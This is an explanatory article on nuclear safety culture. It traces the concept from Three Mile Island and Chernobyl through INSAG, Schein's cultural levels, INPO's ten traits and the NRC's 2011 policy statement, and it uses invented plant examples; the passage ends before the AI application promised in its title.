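# Safety culture in nuclear power: the INPO traits, the NRC policy statement, and their use for high-risk AI

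## What is nuclear safety culture, and where did the idea come from?

Nuclear safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that determine whether people in the nuclear industry put safety first when it conflicts with production, schedule or cost. The term dates from a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by an international group of experts. Two bodies have since shaped its use in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear facilities. The companies that run the reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 to set standards for one another and evaluate how well each company meets them. Both bodies now define nuclear safety culture as the core values and behaviours that result when leaders and individuals collectively commit to putting safety above competing goals.

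### Three Mile Island and the turn to management

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop that reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing heat as they decay. This decay heat is about six or seven per cent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown and still around half a per cent a day later. In a large reactor, half a per cent is some 15 megawatts, enough to boil away the cooling water and damage the fuel if nobody replaces the water. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) lists decay heat, the radioactive by-products and the concentration of energy in the core among the reasons why a nuclear station needs a healthy safety culture as well as the healthy organisational culture that any company would want.

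Electric power companies own and run the US plants under licences from the NRC, so the agency calls them licensees. They are primarily responsible for safety. The NRC writes and enforces binding rules. INPO has no legal powers and relies on evaluations by the operators' peers.

INPO exists because of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the plant's second reactor lost the water supply to its steam generators and shut itself down within seconds, as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments and training, the operators believed the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Decay heat then melted about half of the core, though little radioactivity escaped.

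A presidential commission looked beyond the stuck valve and attributed the fundamental problems more to people than to equipment. The NRC's inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were "management problems" rather than "hardware problems". Rogovin's team also blamed the NRC, which they said had "virtually ignored" operator training, the management of utilities, technical qualifications and the fit between controls and the people who use them. In the NRC's *Safety Culture*, a 2002 survey of research for the agency's reactor safety advisers, J.N. Sorensen quotes both passages and credits the second with setting much of the agenda that the regulator and the industry followed for years. In 1980 the NRC began rating licensees partly on how effectively they managed their plants.

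The idea behind safety culture is older than the term. Sorensen points to Heinrich's domino theory of the 1930s, in which a social environment conducive to accidents is the first of five dominoes to fall.

### Chernobyl and the new term

The term "safety culture" came into use after the second accident, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. On 26 April 1986, the crew of Unit 4 were testing a turbogenerator during a scheduled shutdown. The standard early account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986). It is usually called INSAG-1, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the experts who advise the agency's head. According to INSAG-1, the reactor had fallen to 200 megawatts of heat, although procedures restricted operation below 700. The design was unstable in that range because a rise in power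 caused a further rise. The crew had withdrawn almost all the control rods, although the rules required the equivalent of at least 30 to stay in the core. They had also switched off some important safety systems and blocked an automatic shutdown that would have stopped the reactor earlier. Soviet experts calculated that power reached 100 times its normal level within four seconds.

INSAG wrote the report in the week after it heard the Soviet experts, and warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct. The group later revised its account of the causes in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) but stood by its general conclusions.

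In 1986, though, INSAG placed the root cause in "the so-called human element". It recommended better training with simulators, audits to prevent complacency, and constant awareness among staff of how any departure from procedures could affect safety. It also wanted one senior member of the operating staff to have complete authority over plant safety. It added that formal procedures needed to be supplemented by "the creation and maintenance of a 'nuclear safety culture'", alongside disciplinary measures. INSAG did not define the phrase. When it returned to the idea in a 1988 report on basic safety principles, it referred to the personal dedication and accountability of everyone whose work affects plant safety. Sorensen, in the NRC survey, found it hard to distinguish this from the good practices people had already been recommending. The only addition he could identify was the idea that practices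 matter partly because they create an "environment of safety consciousness".

The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), or INSAG-4, gave the term a proper definition. It described safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" that gives plant safety overriding priority and ensures that safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". INSAG wanted the definition to cover structures as well as attitudes, and organisations as well as individuals. It also wanted the amount of attention to match the size of the problem.

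The rest of INSAG-4 assigns duties at three levels. At the highest level, policy, governments pass laws and fund a regulator, and the operating company publishes a policy that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary. The company also employs enough experienced people that nobody has to rush, keeps an internal safety unit that reports to senior management, and has its board discuss plant safety regularly. At the next level, managers turn the policy into a working environment by defining who is responsible for what, controlling how people do the work, training them and auditing the results. INSAG also said that managers should not base rewards on output alone or punish errors in ways that teach staff to hide them.

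Individuals then respond to the framework that others have built. INSAG asked them for a questioning attitude, a rigorous and prudent approach, and communication. Before starting a job, a worker asks what could go wrong and whether anything is unusual. If a problem comes up, the worker stops and thinks. INSAG considered the individual response especially important because so many people at a plant have safety duties, but it also held senior managers responsible, writing that "Safety Culture flows down from actions by the senior management".

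INSAG expected everyone who read its description to answer, "But this is what we do already". It also admitted that dedication and a questioning attitude are intangible, which makes a company's claim to have them hard to check. It therefore looked for "tangible manifestations" of these attitudes, and supplied an appendix of questions for organisations to ask themselves. Sorensen counted 143 questions, nearly three-quarters of them about operating companies, but found no guidance on how to turn the answers into an overall judgement of a plant.

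### What "culture" adds

Sorensen also complained that INSAG had borrowed the word "culture" without citing any of the research on it. Management writers had adopted the word a few years earlier, often using it informally to mean "the way we do things around here". That definition is usable, but it does not explain why two plants with the same rules behave differently.

The model that the US industry came to use does try to explain this. Edgar Schein, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a leading writer on organisations, described culture at three levels in *Keeping the Edge* (2003), a talk to INPO's conference of chief executives. At the surface are artefacts, which are whatever a newcomer would see and hear, such as the layout of the building, how people talk and behave, and the systems and processes. Artefacts are easy to observe but hard to interpret.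 A visitor may notice that one plant feels informal and another formal, but cannot tell from that which is safer. Below these are espoused values, the reasons people give when asked why they work as they do. At the bottom are assumptions that members have taken for granted for so long that they forget they hold them.

An organisation's underlying assumptions, the third level, show up in mismatches between its stated values and its practices. Schein described a company whose employees carry a card that praises teamwork, while its promotion system makes them compete for jobs. The people there sincerely want teamwork, but the organisation operates on the assumption that individuals get ahead by competing. Staff will see a teamwork programme that doesn't change that assumption as one more "program of the month".

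In a later paper for the IAEA, Schein (2014) explained that a group learns such assumptions by surviving in its environment and holding itself together. INPO defines organisational culture in very similar terms. When assumptions have worked well enough, the group teaches them to new members as the correct way "to perceive, think, act, and feel". If this is right, it is hard to change a culture by announcement, because its members have good evidence from their own experience for what they already believe.

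An invented example illustrates the levels. A maintenance crew is behind schedule in returning a pump to service. The procedure requires a second worker to check each valve's position in person and sign a form, but the second worker signs without looking. The form, the signature and the behaviour are artefacts. If asked about checks in general, the crew would say that safety comes first and that nobody skips a check, which is the espoused value. The crew's underlying assumption is that people who have done a job for twenty years know it better than whoever wrote the procedure, so the second check is really for beginners.

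Schein reported hearing that assumption from hourly workers, who said "we know the job best because we do it". In most organisations he had seen what he called a double safety standard, made up of the official rules and the standard that workers apply from experience when they are short of time or under pressure to produce. The crew in the example are neither careless nor insincere, because they think their way is safe, and on most days it is.

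### Three terms that are easy to confuse with it

Safety culture differs from *safety climate*, which is employees' shared perception of safety at one moment. Surveys capture climate, which Schein listed among the artefacts. The same crew might well report in a questionnaire that their plant takes safety seriously, and mean it. The plant would then get a good score without its managers learning anything about the valves.

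A *safety management system* is the formal apparatus of written procedures, defined responsibilities, training records and audits. In the example, all of these were in place, and an auditor who looked only at the paperwork would have found the form complete. INSAG had this sort of failure in mind when it wrote that good practices are not sufficient "if applied mechanically". The IAEA report still counts those practices as an essential component of safety culture, so it separates the system from the culture less sharply than Schein does.

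A *safety-conscious work environment* is a workplace where people feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement* lists it as one of nine traits of a positive safety culture, and INPO lists it as one of ten. It helps a great deal when someone has noticed a problem but hesitates to speak up. It helps less with the crew with the valves, who aren't afraid to report the missing check but don't see it as something to report.

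Schein also doubted that it made sense to speak of a single safety culture. He told the executives that they already had several, and that the practical problem was to align them. Hourly workers trust their own experience. Operators feel that they run the plant, and they trust teamwork and open communication. Engineers would like to design people out of the system, because people make mistakes. Executives are responsible for the money and tend to think that nobody else in the company can be trusted with it. In Schein's view, each group has something the plant needs, and the worst thing an executive can do is treat the executive outlook as the culture of the whole organisation. His warning seems to apply to company-wide value statements, since executives generally write them.

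### How the definition changed

INSAG's 1991 definition requires that each safety issue get the attention it deserves. The definition in the NRC's 2011 policy statement, which INPO also uses, requires a collective commitment to "emphasize safety over competing goals", which the NRC identifies as production, schedule and cost. It also replaces "characteristics and attitudes" with values and behaviours, and gives the purpose as protecting people and the environment.

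The NRC's definition is also broader than INSAG's, because the NRC wanted one definition for everybody it regulates, including hospitals that use radioactive sources but have no reactor. The IAEA has broadened its own definition in a similar way. Its 2016 text, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), refers to "protection and safety" where INSAG had referred to nuclear plants. The NRC's definition is weaker in one respect, since it calls for people to "emphasize" safety rather than give it overriding priority, as INSAG's did. INPO adds a separate sentence that restores the stronger requirement for commercial nuclear power.

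Read literally, both definitions describe only good cultures, so a plant with bad habits would have no safety culture at all. In Schein's sense, every plant has one, whatever its quality. In practice, INPO and the NRC avoid this problem by adding an adjective. INPO writes of a "healthy" safety culture and the NRC of a "positive" one, and they mean the same thing. INPO holds that every station lies somewhere on a continuum, and that it is possible to tell which end a station is nearer to.

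## What do INPO's ten traits ask of a nuclear plant?

INPO describes the healthy end of that continuum with ten traits. It defines a trait as a pattern of thinking, feeling and behaving in which people emphasise safety over competing priorities. Under the traits, INPO lists 40 attributes, which describe more specifically how each trait shows up in daily work. Most of the content is in the attributes. Most managers would accept "personal accountability" as a goal, but they would need more specific guidance to run a night shift.

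INPO encourages managers to compare the traits in depth with their own day-to-day policies and practices and to work on the differences, but it prescribes no programme or method. The text dates from December 2012 and has two addenda. One describes the behaviour INPO expects from executives, managers, supervisors and individual workers, and the other matches the traits to earlier lists from INPO, the NRC and the IAEA. *Fostering a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2014), from the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), cites an April 2013 revision with the same definition. The list is still in use. The Utilities Service Alliance, a cooperative of nuclear operators, planned culture assessments at Cook, Susquehanna, Comanche Peak and other plants for 2025, and recommended them to staff as a way to immerse themselves in the ten traits.

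### Ten traits in three groups

| Group | Trait | What INPO asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitment to safety | Personal accountability | Everyone knows what they are responsible for and takes the safety of their own work personally. |
| | Questioning attitude | People look for what might be wrong and stop when they are unsure. |
| | Safety communication | Safety information travels up the organisation as freely as down. |
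| Management commitment to safety | Leadership accountability | Leaders put safety first in how they spend money, reward people and behave. |
| | Decision-making | Decisions are systematic and cautious, and one person answers for each. |
| | Respectful work environment | People trust one another and can disagree openly. |
| Management systems | Continuous learning | The plant learns from its own experience, from other plants and from outside reviewers. |
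| | Problem identification and resolution | Staff report problems early, and the plant fixes them according to their importance. |
| | Environment for raising concerns | Anyone can raise a safety concern without fear of retaliation. |
| | Work processes | The plant plans and controls work so that safety margins stay intact. |

The groups resemble the three levels in INSAG's 1991 report, though the boundaries are loose. For example, INPO classes safety communication as an individual commitment, but two of its four attributes are duties of leaders. Leadership accountability has eight attributes, more than any other trait. That fits INPO's view that leaders are responsible for safety culture, although INPO also insists that nobody, from the board of directors down, is exempt.

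Some attributes would also suit a bank or a school, such as the one that everyone should treat everyone else with dignity and respect. Others would change what someone at a reactor does on a particular day. NRC staff and the industry later agreed on examples for all 40 attributes, and the NRC published them in *Safety Culture Common Language* in March 2014. The examples are usually more concrete than the attributes, which makes it easier to see which attributes would affect what people do.

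### The burden of proof

Under the attribute that INPO calls "conservative bias", people should prefer prudent choices to those that are "simply allowable". They should also establish that an action is safe before they go ahead, rather than wait for proof that it is unsafe before they stop.

The two ways of putting the question give different answers only when the evidence is unclear. Suppose nobody can show whether a worn pump will last another week. If the rule is to stop only on proof of danger, the pump keeps running. Under INPO's rule, it comes out of service until somebody shows that it is safe to run. INPO's rule also requires the person who wants to proceed to gather the evidence. Under the opposite rule, that task falls to the person who is worried, who may be junior and have little time or data.

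The preference for prudent choices applies even when a plant is following the rules. For example, a licence might allow a plant to run for three days with one of its two emergency pumps out of service. The company breaks no rule if it uses all three days, but INPO wants the plant's managers to ask whether they should, given what else is going on there.

The NRC's list of agreed examples includes shutting a reactor down when procedures require it, when the safety margin has shrunk unacceptably, or when the reactor's condition is uncertain. The last case is the most demanding because uncertainty alone is enough to require a shutdown. In another example, people do not talk themselves into an assumption just to finish a task.

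INPO does not specify how much evidence it takes to show that something is safe. No action at a nuclear plant is free of risk, and even shutting down a reactor puts some strain on equipment. A cautious manager and a confident one could therefore reach different decisions and both claim to follow the rule. To limit such differences, INPO relies on other attributes, above all a consistent decision process that takes account of risk analysis.

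### Stopping, and who decides

Individual workers should show the same caution by stopping when conditions are uncertain and evaluating the risk before they continue. The agreed examples include equipment that responds unexpectedly and procedures that are unclear or cannot be carried out as written. They also include abnormal instrument readings, which staff should investigate thoroughly before work continues, rather than automatically blaming the instrument.

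INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I* (2009), a supplement to an earlier version of the list, says workers should stay more than one error away from an event with serious consequences. If a job can't be done without leaving only a single barrier, they should spend as little time as possible in that condition. Before starting, they should ask what the action's most likely undesired consequence is.

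Everyone can see that stopping operations costs money, but not whether it prevented an accident. Workers will notice how managers react to the cost, so in 2009 INPO told managers and supervisors to reward people who stop operations for safety reasons, and told executives to support them.

INPO asks for single-point accountability, meaning that one identifiable person answers for each nuclear safety decision. In the NRC's examples, the licensed operators on shift have the authority and responsibility to put the plant in a safe condition when something unexpected happens, and a designated senior operator on the same shift decides whether equipment can perform its safety function. INSAG had made a similar recommendation after Chernobyl.

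One person should be accountable for a decision, because each member of a committee can easily assume that somebody else has checked. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) adds that a single accountable person can keep reassessing the decision as circumstances unfold. Under the agreed examples, leaders should still seek views from different work groups on decisions with large safety consequences, and revisit earlier decisions when new facts call them into question. Review boards and outside advisers can make recommendations, but senior managers remain responsible for the decision.

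### Rewards

INPO asks leaders to make sure that incentives, sanctions and rewards reinforce "behaviors and outcomes that reflect safety as the overriding priority". Statements in support of safety are not enough to meet this standard. If a plant praises caution in its newsletter but pays bonuses for short shutdowns, its staff will conclude that management cares more about short shutdowns.

The agreed examples are mostly about how managers treat the people below them. Managers apply discipline consistently, reward staff who raise safety issues, and consider whether punishing one person will discourage others from speaking up. If it might, they act to counter that effect. None of the five examples mentions executives' own pay. In 2004, INPO more specifically asked that incentive programmes for senior managers lean towards long-term plant performance and safety. The general wording of 2012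 still covers executive bonuses, but a board could more easily overlook them. That seems a weakness, since executives have the most influence over budgets and schedules.

### Reporting small problems

Every US plant has a corrective action programme, a system for recording problems, judging their importance, fixing them and looking for trends. INPO wants a low threshold for entering problems into it. In the agreed examples, workers report near misses and degraded equipment as well as failures, in enough detail for others to set priorities and spot patterns.

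A low threshold for reporting produces many reports, most of them trivial. INPO therefore asks workers to report problems without having to decide whether they matter. Others then evaluate each problem and fix it on a timescale that depends on its significance for safety. Without that evaluation, the important reports would be hard to find among the rest.

Reports of trivial problems are worth keeping because together they can reveal a trend. INPO asks plants to analyse their reports together periodically for adverse patterns. One mislabelled valve is a small matter, but fifteen in a year, all after work by the same contractor, point to a problem with how the plant supervises contractors that no single report would have revealed. In the NRC's examples, plants also look for trends in organisational performance, including safety culture itself, and managers are expected to challenge their staff's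 explanations when a trend is getting worse.

A fall in reports can mean fewer problems or less willingness to report them, so the counts need careful interpretation. When NEI revised its guidance on monitoring culture in 2014, it noted that some sites had concentrated on reviewing data and trends. It wanted them to put more of their effort into self-critical discussion of what the data implied about their culture.

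### A route around the boss

INPO also asks each plant to have a confidential process for raising and resolving concerns that is independent of line management, the chain of supervisors and managers above a worker. Plants commonly call this an employee concerns programme.

*NRC Nuclear Safety Culture Components*, an undated comparison of the NRC's older terms with INPO's, uses "independent" to mean that the programme does not report to the people who would normally have to deal with the issue. If a maintenance technician thinks that the maintenance manager is ignoring a fault, the complaint must not go to that manager. The agreed examples add that whoever handles the concern should be competent to judge it, and that the worker should hear back promptly.

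INPO treats the concerns process as a backup. In its 2009 addendum, INPO tells workers to report problems first to their supervisor and through the corrective action programme, and to use the concerns process for nuclear safety issues that line management isn't addressing satisfactorily. The concerns process still belongs to the company, so its independence is limited. INPO separately asks staff to communicate candidly with regulators and auditors.

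### An invented example: the odd gauge

Imagine a plant that has shut down for refuelling. Each extra day of this outage costs the plant about a million dollars. On the sixth night, the work is eleven hours behind schedule. The control room crew is draining part of the reactor's cooling system so that technicians can open the steam generators in the morning. Decay heat is still warming the fuel, so pumps are circulating the remaining water through a cooler. If the level drops too far, the pumps will draw in air and stop moving water.

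Three gauges show the level. Two show it where the crew wants it, and the third reads 15 centimetres lower. That gauge misread during the last outage, when technicians found an air bubble in its tubing. The procedure requires two working gauges, so the crew may declare the low one faulty and carry on draining.

At an unhealthy plant, an operator mentions the low reading and a colleague replies that this gauge always does that. The shift supervisor, who has twice heard the outage manager ask when the crew will make up the eleven hours, asks an engineer whether there is any evidence that the other two gauges are wrong. There is none, because nobody has looked. Without anyone lying or breaking a rule, the crew hangs a "faulty" tag on the low gauge and continues.

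At a healthy plant, the operator treats the low reading as possibly true (INPO's "questioning attitude") and tells the supervisor ("safety communication"). The supervisor stops the draining and has the crew add water until the level is back where all three gauges agreed. She has the authority to do this without calling a meeting or asking the outage manager. Then she asks what would show that it is safe to continue.

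An engineer checks the drawings and finds that the two gauges that agree share a single connection to the pipework. One blockage could make both read incorrectly, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seemed. The crew compares the amount of water it has drained with the drop in level that should have resulted, and technicians inspect the tubing of all three gauges. The checks take nine hours and cost the company about $375,000.

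The gauge that read low was faulty, with another air bubble in its tubing. The water was never too low at either plant.

The plants now differ in how they respond to the episode. At the healthy one, the plant manager explains at the morning meeting why the draining stopped, thanks the supervisor in front of her colleagues, and does not count the nine hours against her crew. The operator files a report even though the problem is solved. Someone reviewing trends finds the report from the last outage, which the plant had closed as soon as technicians removed the bubble. The plant then changes how it fills the tubing. Engineers also start separating the shared connection, and the plant shares the lesson with other operators.

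At the unhealthy plant, there may be no report, or only one that reads "gauge faulty, repaired". A technician there had noticed the shared connection and raised it, but his supervisor told him to bring it up again after the outage. He lets it drop because he has heard that the last person to delay an outage ended up on permanent night shifts, and the employee concerns office is next to the outage manager's.

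Anyone who judged the two plants by that week's results would prefer the unhealthy one, which avoided the same harm and finished nine hours sooner. Its crew has also now ignored the low gauge twice and been right both times. If Schein's account of how groups come to take assumptions for granted applies here, they will be quicker to ignore it next time, even when the shared connection is blocked and only the low gauge is correct.

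### Do safety and production conflict?

INPO plays down this conflict. It calls safety, production and cost control necessary goals for a commercial plant and considers them "quite complementary". It says most plants achieve high levels of safety along with impressive production and competitive costs, helped by decisions that take a long-term view.

Over several years, this is plausible. A plant that fixes small faults early should have fewer long unplanned shutdowns, and a serious accident would end production altogether. But this doesn't help the supervisor on the sixth night of the outage, who has to spend $375,000 of the company's money without knowing whether she will get anything for it. INPO's definition of a trait also implies that priorities compete, since there would be little point in making safety the "overriding priority" if nothing ever had to give way to it. The two positions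 are consistent if INPO means that safety pays on average over time, and that staff should choose it even when it visibly doesn't.

INPO gives no figures for the claim. It also appeals to "experience" when it says that shortfalls in the traits contribute significantly to events at plants, citing accidents from Three Mile Island to Fukushima. INPO based the 2012 text on the industry's interpretation of its own history. Researchers have since used staff surveys to examine which traits are associated with better performance.

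INPO is more cautious about how precisely anyone can place a plant on the continuum. It advises leaders to measure the health of their culture frequently but to pay more attention to trends than to absolute values. For example, a fall from 85 to 80 per cent in a year matters more than the score of 80 itself. INPO also hopes that treating culture as a matter of degree will make people more comfortable discussing theirs, including with regulators, because they don't have to declare it good or bad.

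### From eight principles to ten traits

INPO first published a list of this kind in 2004. Two years earlier, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel, and INPO reviewed its own part in missing the problem. Tollison (2004), INPO's president, told the NRC's chairman in a letter that INPO needed to recognise safety culture problems better and address them more openly. He specifically mentioned excessive production pressure. INPO sent plants a preliminary version of the list in November 2003 and published the final one a year later, after plants had tried it out.

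The 2004 list had eight principles:

1. Each person answers for nuclear safety, whatever their job.
2. Leaders show by what they do that safety matters to them.
3. People throughout the organisation trust one another.
4. Safety comes first when people make decisions.
5. Staff treat nuclear technology as different from other technologies.
6. The organisation encourages people to question what they see.
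7. It learns from experience.
8. It keeps checking how safe the plant is.

Tollison attached a summary of how plants had used the draft. At one plant, candidates for shift manager had to explain to the vice president why nuclear is different. Another surveyed about 150 employees. A third took a year of underlying causes from its corrective action programme, sorted them under the principles, and averaged the scores to find the weakest principles. Plants also used the draft to review refuelling outages and work out how they could have made some of the decisions better. INPO had not prescribed any of these methods.

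The 2012 version rearranges the 2004 principles but keeps most of their substance. Problem reporting, raising concerns, communication and work processes had been scattered among the principles, and each became a trait. The special character of nuclear technology, previously its own principle, became one attribute of a questioning attitude. Constant examination of safety became mainly a duty of leaders. Decision-making stayed on INPO's list, although it was not among the NRC's nine traits, and was added to the shared vocabulary at a workshop in December 2011. INPO also gave each attribute a short code so that plants and inspectors can refer to the same one.

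In 2004, INPO defined safety culture as an organisation's values and behaviours, "modeled by its leaders and internalized by its members", that make nuclear safety the overriding priority. The current definition refers instead to a collective commitment by leaders and individuals, which gives ordinary staff a more active role than absorbing what their leaders model.

Some of the most demanding requirements are new to the list. Plants are now expected to show that an action is safe before proceeding, set a low threshold for reporting, and provide a channel for concerns outside line management. The 2004 text already included single-point accountability, choosing prudent actions over merely allowable ones, and not proceeding when uncertain. *NRC Nuclear Safety Culture Components* lists the three new requirements in the NRC's column but not in INPO's. The industry seems to have adopted them from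 the NRC when the two agreed on common terms. They may not have been new to the plants, since INPO had published separate guidance on corrective action programmes in 1999 and on operational decisions in 2001.

INPO also left some useful warnings out of the new list. In 2004 it had cautioned that badly communicated production goals can send mixed signals about safety and that focusing on a narrow set of performance indicators is risky, and it had warned against groupthink by name. It had also asked companies to consider, when choosing and evaluating managers, whether they would contribute to a strong safety culture. The 2012 attributes cover some of this in general terms, but a manager with only the later list would have to work out the specific dangers alone.

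### Adoption outside the United States

Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) after Chernobyl to do internationally much of what INPO does in the United States. In May 2013, WANO published the traits under INPO's title, replacing a set of principles from 2006, and applied them to all types of reactor. It kept the definition, the three groups, the ten traits and the 40 attributes. Most of its edits are small, such as changing "safety" to "nuclear safety". WANO gave operators in very different countries a list written largely by Americans, although INPO's advisers had included people from Canada, France, Japan, South Africa and elsewhere.

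The IAEA later tried to make the list easier to use across countries and industries. Its working document *A Harmonized Safety Culture Model* (2020) explains that existing guidance concentrated on power plants, relied on Western ideas of safety culture and was hard to translate. The agency held workshops with participants from many countries in 2016, and more in 2017 on the needs of medicine. The resulting model still has ten traits and closely resembles WANO's version. The IAEA does not intend it as a checklist and recommends that each industry adapt it. INPO had similarly described its 2009 addendum as representative, not comprehensive.

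A few of the changes fill gaps in INPO's list. The IAEA holds people accountable for how they achieve results as well as for the results, and wants companies to give weight to safety when they promote people. It replaces single-point accountability with the looser requirement that responsibility for decisions be specific and well defined. It also adds an attribute called resilience, the ability to adapt to events that no procedure or plan covers. INPO's main instruction for such events is to stop and put the plant in a safe condition, which works as long as the crew knows what a safe condition is and can still reach it.

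## What does the NRC policy statement say, and why is it not a rule?

The NRC could have written a binding rule on safety culture, whereas INPO can only ask plants to live up to its traits. The NRC chose instead to issue the *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), which it cannot enforce against anybody. The statement took effect on 14 June 2011, eighteen months before INPO published its list. It guides the agency's staff and sets out what the Commission, the five appointed members who head the NRC, expects of everyone else.

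### What the NRC expects, and from whom

The Commission expects every organisation to keep up a positive safety culture, in proportion to how much its work matters for safety and security. It then gives the definition that INPO also uses, and nine traits:

- leadership safety values and actions
- problem identification and resolution
- personal accountability
- work processes
- continuous learning
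- environment for raising concerns
- effective safety communication
- respectful work environment
- questioning attitude

INPO lists the same nine traits as the NRC under slightly different names, plus decision-making. The NRC describes each trait in one sentence, and some of those sentences add little to the trait's name. For example, it describes effective safety communication as "Communications maintain a focus on safety". The NRC also says that other traits may matter.

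The traits are brief partly because they have to suit many kinds of organisation. The NRC addresses them to operators of power reactors, research reactors and fuel factories, and to hospitals, clinics, industrial radiographers, licence applicants and makers of safety-related parts. Some of these, such as a two-person radiography crew, have no outage manager or review board.

The NRC's *Briefing on Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011), the transcript of a hearing that January, records objections to including parts makers in the policy. Tom Houghton of NEI, the trade association, described a manufacturer that sells one per cent of its output to the nuclear industry and might leave the market if customers wrote safety culture into its contracts. Robert Link, who managed safety and licensing at a fuel factory, doubted that the NRC had jurisdiction over vendors and suggested leaving them out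 for now. The Commission kept them in, reasoning that they need a good safety culture for the same reasons as everyone else.

The NRC's reach has a larger gap in the many states that have signed agreements to regulate certain radioactive materials in its place. The agency can only encourage these "Agreement States" and their licensees to adopt the policy. Link put these licensees at more than 85 per cent of the national total. The NRC regulates every power reactor itself, so the gap mostly concerns hospitals and industrial users.

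The policy covers security as well as safety, although the word "security" appears in neither the definition nor the traits. The NRC asks organisations to look for places where the two conflict. For example, a locked door that slows an intruder also slows an operator on the way to close a valve.

### Two disclaimers

The Commission limited how its staff may use the policy. It noted that "these traits were not developed to be used for inspection purposes" and that the NRC "will not monitor or trend values". It left that monitoring to each organisation's own programme. The NRC may still monitor performance, such as whether a crew skipped a check, and treat poor performance as a possible sign of a cultural problem.

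The commissioners settled the final wording of both sentences in March 2011, in *Staff Requirements* (2011), the NRC memorandum that approved the text with changes. They added the sentence about values. They also cut the staff's statement that the traits "are not necessarily inspectable", leaving only a description of what the traits were for. This seems to leave room for inspecting against the traits later. Finally, they softened the main expectation from saying that organisations "will" take the necessary steps to saying that they "should".

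The commissioners worried that nobody had explained in detail how the policy would work in practice. They told the staff to do nothing beyond "communication and education" without further approval. A year later they unanimously approved a plan for implementing the policy (NRC, *Commission Voting Record*, 2012).

The sentence about values fits an objection that Commissioner George Apostolakis had raised at the January hearing. He asked whether it was "the business of a federal agency" to evaluate people's values, and said he would have defined safety culture by behaviour alone. Houghton replied that the definition needed values because they drive behaviour, but agreed that the NRC should look at performance and infer the rest.

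Apostolakis had already considered this issue as a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he supervised an undergraduate thesis on what a regulator could reasonably assess. In that thesis, *Safety Culture in the Nuclear Power Industry*, Alexander (2004) argued that safety culture is a sensitive subject for regulators because it mixes operations with management. A regulator normally stays out of management decisions unless a serious incident has happened or is imminent. Alexander concluded that a regulator who wants to act earlier should concentrate on attributes that show up in performance.

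### The incidents behind the policy

The NRC had already issued two narrower statements, each after trouble at a plant. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. Its 1989 statement on plant operations stressed the personal dedication of everyone whose work affects safety. It also made managers responsible for a healthy safety culture and a professional control room.

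The second case was Millstone in Connecticut, where workers suffered retaliation for reporting safety problems. The best known was George Galatis, an engineer who had objected to the way the plant moved used fuel into its cooling pool. In May 1996 the Commission published a statement on the freedom to raise concerns, saying that it expects all licensees and their contractors to maintain a safety-conscious work environment. The statement covers concerns that employees take to the NRC as well as to their own managers. The NRC went further at Millstone that October, issuing a binding order that required the owner to hire an outside organisation to oversee how the company handled employees' concerns.

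Two later events exposed gaps in these statements. The corrosion at Davis-Besse in 2002 showed that a plant could have serious cultural problems beyond fear of retaliation. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC also imposed stricter security requirements and found that some plants were carrying them out badly. In the most visible case, security guards slept in a "ready room" during their shift at Peach Bottom, where operators had slept on duty twenty years earlier. Across the security cases, the NRC found complacency, weak supervision, poor training and barriers to raising concerns.

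In February 2008 the Commission told its staff to extend the policy on safety culture to security and to every kind of licensee.

### How the wording came about

The NRC's *Draft Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2009) addressed only licensees and certificate holders. A notice about the draft, kept online by the citizens' group Three Mile Island Alert, gives its definition of safety culture. The definition added "behaviors" and "security" to INSAG's 1991 definition and still called safety and security issues "an overriding priority".

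The definition of safety culture that the NRC later adopted came from a three-day workshop in February 2010. The panel included people from hospitals, industry, fuel plants, reactors, INPO and NEI, and members of the public. They first described a good safety culture in their own words. Their list, which the NRC kept, includes root cause analysis, "I will get enough sleep before working" and a promise not to be a "wild cowboy" with radioactive material. The participants then sorted these items under eight traits and agreed on the definition.

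Their definition dropped "security", which many thought would confuse hospitals and other users of radioactive materials. It also replaced "overriding priority" with "emphasize safety over competing goals", which the hearing shows was a compromise. Billie Garde, a lawyer who often represents nuclear workers, had wanted to keep the stronger phrase. Ed Maher, the president of the Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation protection, found even the weaker one "somewhat of a bothersome statement". He said that in a rescue or in nuclear medicine, a drastic step taken for safety could do more harm than the safety problem. The NRC's press release on the day of publication still described safety as "an overriding priority".

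The two published drafts drew 76 comments, many of which simply agreed. The first draft had set out a longer list of characteristics in a separate section. Several people wanted the traits in the statement itself, and the NRC moved them there. Others asked for guidance, or asked how the agency planned to "enforce" the policy. One commenter called a policy statement "largely inadequate" for setting broad performance standards. The NRC thought the commenter had misunderstood or disregarded what a policy statement is for, but the commenter may have understood this and wanted a rule.

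### Why "questioning attitude" came late

The workshop's eight traits did not include a questioning attitude. Participants suggested it, along with avoiding complacency, but placed both under the trait about reporting problems without fear.

They fit poorly there, because complacent people, like the crew with the valves, see nothing to report. Garde, who had spent much of her career on retaliation cases, told the commissioners that Davis-Besse had shown retaliation "is not the number one risk".

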